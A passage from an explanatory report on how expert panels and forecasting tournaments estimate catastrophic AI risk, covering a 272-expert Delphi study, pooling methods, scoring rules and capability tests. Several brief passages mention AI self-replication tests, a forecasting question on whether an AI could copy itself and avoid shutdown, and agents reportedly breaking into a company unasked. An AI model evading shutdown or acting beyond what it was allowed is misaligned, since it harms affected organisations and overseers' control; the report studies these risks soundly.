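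and the information score is the average over all the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 gets zero, because those numbers merely spread the probability evenly. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. In the example, the well-calibrated expert would get about 150 times the weight of the overconfident one, even if the overconfident expert's information score were three times as high.

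Analysts have used the model to study nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, among other risks. When Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies in 2017, they calculated the weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. In most of the studies, weighting by performance did better than weighting everyone equally. This shows that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others, but analysts still have to assume that it predicts performance on the question they care about.

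For AI that assumption is hard to justify. A test question should draw on the same knowledge as the real question, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to ask about. Questions about published benchmark scores are a weak substitute because experts already know most of the scores or can look them up in seconds. Such questions also test knowledge of models, while the probability of a $100bn attack depends just as much on criminals, insurers and hospital computer systems. An expert who judged the models of 2024 well may also misjudge those released in 2027.

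Organisers could partly solve this by using results that are not yet public. For example, before AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy, it could have asked a panel to estimate how many hours a successful run took. An insurer could supply last quarter's cyber claims before publishing them. Ten or 20 such questions would at least identify the most overconfident experts, though they would reveal little about whether 1% or 10% is the better estimate for a catastrophe.

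### The study of 272 experts

In late 2025, researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a large Delphi study of AI risks. Their report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in June 2026. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries. Each needed either two years of relevant work or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people from a database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 20% completed the survey. Other panelists joined through a public form or professional networks.

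The experts considered 24 risks, including fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment and AI systems pursuing their own goals. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November, and 214 people (79%) completed all three.

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, other people's comments and summaries of those comments. Some engaged with the arguments. One expert decided after further reflection that governments were highly responsible for AI that works worse for some groups of people. Another complained that colleagues were treating users as innocent victims of toxic content when many users request it. In later rounds, the survey form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but meant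 that an unchanged answer could reflect either a firm opinion or a lack of effort.

Experts rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. The scale described ten kinds of harm at each level, including the three shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
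| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1m | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1m to $100m | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m to $10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100bn or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

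The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for only five risks, but still at least 5% for all 24. The next table gives the average probabilities for the five risks with the highest average severity.

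| Risk | Experts who claimed to know the risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

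Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations.

The researchers also asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority of answers matched the median itself. The methods section sets this majority at more than 60%, but the supplement sets it at more than 50%. Experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where they rated somebody extremely vulnerable, but in only 14% of the cases where they rated somebody moderately vulnerable. Part of this gap comes from the rule, because when the median is five, the top of the scale, at least half the answers must be five, which almost meets the majority condition.

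The researchers did not apply the consensus rule to severity, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The study therefore does not show a consensus that 18 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### What counted as catastrophic

When experts estimated the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, they could have been thinking of a million deaths, $100bn in losses, or a harm that nobody can count in deaths or dollars, such as a worldwide loss of privacy, so an official could easily misread the figure as a one-in-five chance of a million deaths. These harms vary widely in severity. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold with fewer than 2,000 deaths, while the researchers suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be as bad as more than 100 million deaths. Their example of a catastrophic infrastructure failure was several countries losing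 power. Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, and although the blackout was serious, few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths.

The scale is also unclear about whether experts should add up financial losses over the five years. One panellist, quoted in the supplement, wrote that even with pragmatic mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20bn a year. Over five years that comes to $100bn, the threshold for a catastrophe, although the same panellist was discussing deaths in the hundreds. An expert who counted only the worst single event would rate discrimination much lower. The scale also had no level for losses between $10bn and $100bn, which was a problem for experts who expected a loss of $50bn. The researchers had raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10bn after a pilot, partly because some risks already did more damage than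 that every year.

Another panellist asked whether the ratings should measure all the harm that involves AI or only the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds compared with the alternative. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works badly for some patients and so delays their transplants. These patients might be no better off without the formula if the alternative were an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover. Without a clear instruction, experts could have interpreted the question either way.

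News reports left out even more of the definition. The 21.5% is the average probability that dangerous AI capabilities will lead to catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions, not the chance that AI will gain these capabilities or a share of scientists. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that AI had a 20% chance of either acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or doing enough harm to kill millions of people. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) claimed that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

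That condition matters because governments and companies will probably take further precautions, so the business-as-usual figures are not what the panel expects to happen. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid steering the experts, and accept that different people may have imagined different policies. With these mitigations, the estimated risk from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, a cut of more than 40%. The official can't safely use this figure in place of the assumption that the security test removes 20% of the expected loss, because some experts may have been imagining a test before release and others an international treaty. The severity ratings of all 24 risks fell by a similar amount, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, so many experts may simply have applied a general discount.

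### What the intervals show

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities shows how much the average might have changed with a different set of similar experts, not how close the average is to the actual risk. The researchers say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line. The interval for false information extends below that line, so the count of 18 is uncertain.

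The interval also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A rough calculation from its width and the size of the group puts the standard deviation of individual answers at about 25 points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low probabilities and a smaller number very high ones, so the typical answer was probably well below 21.5%. One person could also change the average a lot in the smallest group, the 34 environmental experts. If one of them had answered 0% instead of 70%, the average for that risk would have fallen by about two points, to roughly 10%.

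Selection bias may also have raised the figures, and the researchers add that experts may be especially worried about their own subject. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that another expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at just 0.3%, though the two panels may have had different catastrophes in mind. When the MIT and Queensland researchers asked all the experts to choose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked only 20th for severity.

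### Adding up the risks

In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the panel's figures for the 18 catastrophes to get the chance that at least one will happen. They never asked the panel for this probability. If each catastrophe had a probability of exactly 10% and they were independent, the answer would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

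The risks overlap, since an AI-designed biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. They also share causes, since a race between developers could weaken security, concentrate power and spread dangerous capabilities at once. If all 18 labels described the same event, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The panel's answers don't show how far the risks overlap or share causes, so they can't be used to calculate the exact chance.

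Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said in the press release that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of 10% as intolerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the same of most established risk frameworks. Engineers can test valves and count past failures, so their estimates are better founded than this 10%, which weakens the argument. Some of the frameworks the researchers cite are American dam guidelines, which focus on the chance that people will die, so they are not directly comparable with an estimate that includes financial losses and damage to privacy.

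The study is more useful for choosing which risks to examine next. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top for both severity and concern, so they are good candidates for closer study. The exact order matters less, because the top three risks had the same average severity of 3.49 out of 5. The researchers also note that they did not ask which measures would work or what those measures would cost, and the official needs to know both before adopting a rule.

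### Three ways to pool the answers

Suppose the five security specialists still answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50% after the last round. The mean is 12.6% and the median is 2%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 2.9%. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives roughly 0.001, 0.010, 0.020, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 0.000000023, and its fifth root is 0.0297. Converting this back into a probability gives 0.0297 / 1.0297, or 2.9%.

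The official's break-even point is 5%, so the mean supports the security test but the other two methods do not. The table also shows what happens if one specialist gives a more extreme answer.

| Pooling method | Original answers | Highest answer is 90%, not 50% | Lowest answer is 0.0001%, not 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.6% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |

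Taking the mean makes sense if the official believes that one of the five specialists is right but doesn't know which. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being the true probability, so the overall chance of an attack is the average of the five answers. The mean also suits a calculation of expected losses, because it accounts for the possibility that the most worried specialist is right. But one answer can dominate the mean. Here the 50% answer contributes 10 of the 12.6 percentage points, and the mean of the other four is 3.3%.

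If that specialist had typed 50 instead of 5 by mistake, the median would not have changed. This makes the median a good choice for a large survey of busy people, some of whom will misread the question. But the median would have stayed the same even if the specialist had answered 50 because of strong evidence of a planned attack. The median can also mislead when a panel has split into two camps, as in the AI Risk Barometer, where few respondents were close to the median probability of losing control of AI.

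The geometric mean of odds uses every answer and treats a move from 1% to 0.1% as a large change, as people who estimate rare events usually do. It also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone agrees that a piece of news doubles the odds of an attack, the pooled odds double whether the experts update before or after pooling. Analysts use odds because the geometric means of the probabilities don't add up to 100%. In this example, they would be 2.5% for an attack and 84.7% for no attack. The method's weakness is that it is sensitive to very low answers. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts believe, so the method suits a panel that can distinguish between one in a thousand and one in a million.

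All three methods can produce estimates that are too cautious when experts have separate evidence. Suppose two analysts both start with a probability of 10%, and each then finds an independent clue that raises it to 30%. Someone with both clues should estimate about 62%, but any of the three averages would still be 30%. Some forecasters therefore "extremise" the pooled figure by pushing it further from 50%. This would be risky for the cyberattack question, because most AI experts have read the same reports. It would also lower the estimate, because 2.9% is below 50%. One common formula raises the odds to a power, and a power of 1.5 would reduce the estimate to 0.5%.

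The official should choose a method for combining the answers before seeing them, and publish the results from the other methods too. Here the mean is the natural starting point, because the rule's expected benefit is proportional to the probability of an attack. But the official has no reason to weight the specialists equally if one of them has a poor argument. If the other four share the remaining weight equally, the rule's expected benefit covers its cost as long as the specialist who answered 50% gets a weight of at least 3.7%. The decision therefore depends on whether the official thinks this specialist has at least about a one-in-27 chance of being right.

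That is much easier to investigate than a pooled figure of 12.6%. The official can ask the specialist which companies would have to fail, for how long, and how the losses would reach $100bn, and then ask banks and cloud companies whether this could happen. If all five specialists had answered 12.6%, the mean would be the same, but the official would have no single argument to check and less reason to delay the rule.

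Organisers should publish every answer, without names, and the main reasons for the highest and lowest ones. A chart with a dot for each expert is enough for a small panel. In a large study, organisers can give the median, the mean and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. The MIT and Queensland researchers have put their data online, so other analysts can calculate these figures for each of the 24 risks.

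## Checking forecasts against what happened

An official deciding how much weight to give the specialist who answered 50% could look at that person's earlier forecasts. Comparing specialists fairly requires a score that covers many forecasts.

### Scoring forecasts

The most widely used measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives event i the probability pᵢ, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score over N events is

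(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the chance that hackers will break into each of ten companies next year. Hackers then break into two of them. The first forecaster gave every company 20%, so the score is the average of two squared errors of 0.8² and eight of 0.2², which is 0.16. The second gave 70% to the two companies that were hacked and 30% to the other eight. Every squared error is 0.3², so this forecaster gets a better (lower) score of 0.09.

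The first forecaster was perfectly calibrated, since two in ten of the events given 20% happened. The second was poorly calibrated, since all the 70% events happened and none of the 30% events did. But the second forecaster could tell likely events from unlikely ones. If a cyber agency had enough staff to inspect only two companies, the first forecaster's numbers wouldn't help it choose which. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than an inability to make this distinction. Once the agency notices that the second forecaster is always too cautious, it can adjust the numbers.

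Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.16 from saying 20%, and 0.17 from saying 10% or 30%.

The score is much less useful for rare events. If one specialist gives the $100bn cyberattack a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, their scores on that question differ by only about 0.0001. That difference would be too small to notice among their scores on ordinary questions, even though a tenfold difference in probability could decide whether a rule is justified. Some analysts use a logarithmic score, which penalises the second specialist much more heavily than the first if the attack happens, but it also barely separates them if the attack doesn't happen.

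### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to score people who also forecast catastrophes began in 2022 with the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects answered 172 questions, first alone and then in teams. Some questions were about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. The institute paid participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that other participants found useful.

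The 2100 AI extinction forecasts mentioned earlier, with medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, came from the tournament. Extinction included any fall in the human population below 5,000, according to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

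Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. They also pointed to earlier failed predictions about advanced AI. Those who gave high estimates replied that AI had recently progressed faster than expected, that it could cause a catastrophe in many ways, and that it might need to succeed only once.

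Arguments about AI do not explain the whole gap. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that people who gave high probabilities to AI catastrophes also tended to give high probabilities to nuclear and biological catastrophes. Some participants may have found disasters of all kinds more plausible than others did.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, even though participants were paid for persuasive arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where events would not soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short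 term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

That pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone can expect little danger before 2030 and great danger once AI surpasses human abilities without contradiction. The format may also have hindered persuasion. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants complained of slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username, and one said they often waited over a week for feedback. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

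### What had happened by 2025

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have since been answered. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

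| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results were hardly independent. Faster progress in language models would raise them all, so anyone who underestimated that progress would be wrong on all four. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected much more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity.

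Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and the formulas predict such outcomes well. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the trend formula either.

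The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the test was weak. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and with at most 169 participants, a real correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected. The tournament therefore gives officials no reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried forecasters more on extinction, but it does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant.

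### A panel that keeps answering

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, because a one-time tournament cannot show how opinions change as AI improves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a way to find out what these groups believe about AI and why. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 58 superforecasters, 1,022 members of the public and 277 experts, who included computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

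One question shows how quickly results can catch up with such a panel's forecasts. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

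Models had thus passed the public's forecast more than seven months before its target date and were 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast. The median expert also gave an even chance that models would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, which requires less than one and a half further doublings. The institute had already judged, in its report on an earlier wave, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

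On average, LEAP's panellists have raised their forecasts of AI's impact somewhat. LEAP asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

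Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey designed partly to track the view that automated AI research will cause a surge in AI abilities. Staff at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about such a surge, and the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in that survey. They did well on a hacking benchmark, where AI improved faster than the combined forecast, but their worst results came from expecting too much progress on tests of programming and AI research. The ranks are impressive, but they cover only staff who agreed to be named, and colleagues with poor results had more reason to decline.

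### Forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included direct questions about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The summary does not give the number of respondents.

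Panellists estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from AI under two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert puts the risk under slow progress at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and under rapid progress at 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

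To combine these figures into one overall probability, an official would need to know how likely each scenario is, including the moderate one between them. The 23% for rapid progress that the institute published in 2025 cannot be used for this because, as titotal explained, it was a forecast of how panellists would vote. Without reliable probabilities for the scenarios, an official can conclude only that the experts' overall figure for 2030 probably lies between 0.08% and 1%.

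A law slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by a factor of five. Panellists on both sides thought that fast progress raises risk by leaving less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress may also differ in other ways that a law might not change, for example because states are racing each other.

Experts and superforecasters thought smaller harms were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100bn of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters are not simply optimists about AI, since they thought such an event was more likely than the experts did.

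Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. For experts, this implies a probability of about 31% by that year. That figure cannot be compared with the official's 5% break-even point for a $100bn cyberattack, because a single plane crash caused by an AI system could meet the 50-death condition.

### Why short-term success proves little

Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2030, another gives it 0.5%, and an official finds them equally credible. The first person gives a 95% chance of no catastrophe, and the second gives 99.5%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the odds that the first person's view is the better one fall from 1:1 to 0.95:0.995, so the official's confidence in that view falls only from 50% to 48.8%.

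About 50 such periods without a catastrophe would move the odds to ten to one. A catastrophe would immediately shift them tenfold in the other direction, but by then the forecast would be useless as a warning.

Questions about benchmarks are settled much sooner and can show who understands AI progress. Experts gave the olympiad result alone almost four times the probability that superforecasters did. A forecast of extinction, however, also depends on whether very capable systems would try to harm people, whether they could, and how governments would respond. Nobody has a track record on these questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) similarly argues that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

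A short-term record is still useful. If the specialist who answered 50% had repeatedly given high probabilities to attacks that never happened, the official would have reason to doubt the estimate.

### Partial remedies

Adding a condition to a long-range question can help show why forecasters disagree. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold. Only 23 experts answered, but the result suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about how dangerous AGI would be and less about whether it would arrive. Further evidence that AGI is coming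 soon would therefore not be enough to make them agree.

At most one of LEAP's scenarios will have occurred by 2031, so nobody can ever score the forecasts that assume the others.

Another approach is to look for events that happen sooner and should change people's minds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their beliefs. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or one percentage point out of 20.

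Intermediate events are more useful when they are closer to the harm in question. For cybercrime, LEAP asked about losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21bn in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25bn in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31bn if it is rapid, rising to $46bn and $70bn in 2031. The official can check the 2026 forecasts as soon as the FBI publishes its figures for that year. Those figures would be more informative about ordinary fraud than about a single enormous attack, but losses of $45bn in 2026 would be a good reason to revise the other forecasts.

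Such questions still need careful wording. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because both models had already been released. A table of results that listed only "no restriction yet" would leave out an event that most people would call a restriction.

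When no event will settle a question in time, organisers can score forecasters on how well they predict other groups' answers, a method called "reciprocal scoring". The 2022 tournament used it for all questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and the best predictors earned more. The best predictors were also less worried about extinction from AI. The median probability they gave for it by 2100 was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% in the top fifth of experts, although that group of experts had only five people.

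Someone who can predict opposing views has at least understood them, and Hadshar mentions some evidence that people who do this well are also more accurate in the short term. But the method measures how well people know others' opinions. If most participants were wrong about AI, someone who was right but assumed that others agreed would score badly. Both groups were also equally good at predicting the experts, so the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may already have known each other's views.

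### Comparing the studies

The main surveys and forecasts have produced figures from 0.08% to 70%. Nearly all of these figures differ in the event and period they cover and the kind of respondent they come from, and some are averages while others are medians. The table includes the AI Impacts surveys, the AI Risk Barometer and the Delphi study of 272 experts.

| Study | Event | Horizon | Respondents | Statistic | Figure |
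|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 1,321 AI researchers | Median; mean | 5%; 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Same | None | Some of 1,580 AI researchers | Median; mean | 10%; 18.3% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 29 AI experts; 88 superforecasters | Median | 3%; 0.38% |
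| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 30 AI experts; 88 superforecasters | Median | 12%; 2.13% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, project with 22 people | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse due to AI | 2100 | Worried group; sceptical group | Median | 20%; 0.12% |
| AI Risk Barometer, 2026 | AI kills over 10 million people | 2050 | Those of 111 US security practitioners who answered | Share giving at least 10% | 26% |
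| Delphi study, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100bn in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities, with no further precautions | 2030 | 120 experts | Mean | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2030 | Experts | Median | 0.08% if progress is slow; 1% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | Same | 2100 | Experts | Median | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
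| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100bn of damage | 2050 | Experts; superforecasters; public | Median | 62%; 70%; 35% |

The barometer's 26% is the share of people who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or higher, not itself a probability of catastrophe. It is in the table only to show that the figures in the last column aren't directly comparable.

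The same people give very different probabilities when the definition of the event or the time frame changes. In the tournament, changing the event from extinction to the death of 10% of humanity raised the AI experts' median fourfold and the superforecasters' nearly sixfold. Moving the end date for the 10% question from 2030 to 2100 raised the experts' median from 0.35% to 12%, and the superforecasters' from 0.01% to 2.13%. The choice of statistic also matters. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

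Effects of this size could explain much of the most striking contrast in the table. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for 2030 is more than 20 times LEAP's 1% under rapid progress, and about 270 times its 0.08% under slow progress. But LEAP counted only events with hundreds of millions of deaths as catastrophes, while the Delphi panel also counted events with $100bn in losses. When LEAP asked about an event with the same financial threshold, the experts' answers implied a probability of about 15% by 2031. The comparison is rough, because LEAP's question also counted any event with 50 deaths and the Delphi figure is a mean. Still, the two panels may disagree about the risk far less than it appears from their headline figures.

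Definitions explain less of the disagreement among the 22 people in the institute's later project. When the institute asked them instead for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group's median rose to 32% and the sceptics' to 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, so part of the dispute was about whether humanity could recover from a disaster. But the gap between them widened from about 20 percentage points to 31.

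Definitions also can't explain why the tournament's AI experts were five to eight times as worried as its superforecasters, since both groups answered the same questions. The choice of experts can matter as much as the choice between experts and forecasters. For the same threshold of 10% of humanity by 2100, the tournament's 30 AI experts gave 12% in 2022 with no assumption about the speed of progress, while LEAP's experts gave only 10% in 2026 even assuming rapid progress. The lower figure may only reflect a different choice of experts, rather than a decline in concern. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long been concerned about AI, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted under the institute's announcement. LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers.

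## Measuring what AI systems can do

Experts disagree partly about how capable AI systems are, which researchers can measure with capability tests. For the official considering a security test for new models, a high score matters only if it means a $100bn cyberattack is more likely, and several other conditions have to hold before a high-scoring model leads to damage.

### From a test score to a harm

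| Link | What must be true for a $100bn cyberattack | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The model can find and exploit weaknesses in software | Capability tests |
| Usefulness | A real attacker does better with the model than without it | Trials comparing people with and without AI |
| Access | The attacker can get the model and get round its safeguards | Tests of safeguards; releases of open models |
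| Intent | Somebody wants to do damage on this scale | Police and intelligence work |
| Defences | The victims fail to notice or stop the attack | Exercises on defended networks; past attacks |
| Harm | The losses reach $100bn | Insurance claims and economic data |

Capability tests usually show only whether an AI system can complete a task, not whether it would carry out an attack without being asked. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had asked them to attack the company, so keeping the model away from criminals would not have prevented the break-in.

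Political persuasion is one area where AI abilities have grown without a visible rise in harm. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI experiments in which larger models changed people's opinions in conversation more than smaller ones did. But AISI's early research, including a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters and two randomised trials, found no sign that people believed more misinformation as a result.

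### Validity and reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it measures what people think it measures. A clock that is always ten minutes slow is reliable but not valid, because it shows the wrong time.

AI models are hard to measure reliably because they often respond differently to the same task. AISI usually runs each task ten times. If a model succeeds in five of ten attempts, its true success rate on that task could be between about 24% and 76%. Averages over many tasks vary much less.

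The validity of a test score depends on how people use it. In AISI's tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from below 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, and D'Cruz and colleagues caution that success does not guarantee that a model could do the same in a real setting. The score is reasonable evidence that the skills are improving, but it does not estimate the chance that a model will escape.

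An official can judge most indicators by asking:

- Which link between ability and harm does it measure, and what evidence is there for the others?
- What is the comparison: an expert, a novice with a search engine, or last year's model?
- How many tasks and attempts produced the figure, and how wide is its margin of error?
- Would another team scoring the same attempts get the same figure?
- Has anyone checked that high scorers also do better outside the test?
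- Can the score still rise if the next model is better?
- Who ran the test, and could the developer have stopped them from publishing?

### METR's time horizon

Most benchmark scores are percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing the questions. METR's time horizon, which LEAP's panellists tried to forecast, instead expresses ability in terms of how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current method and results.

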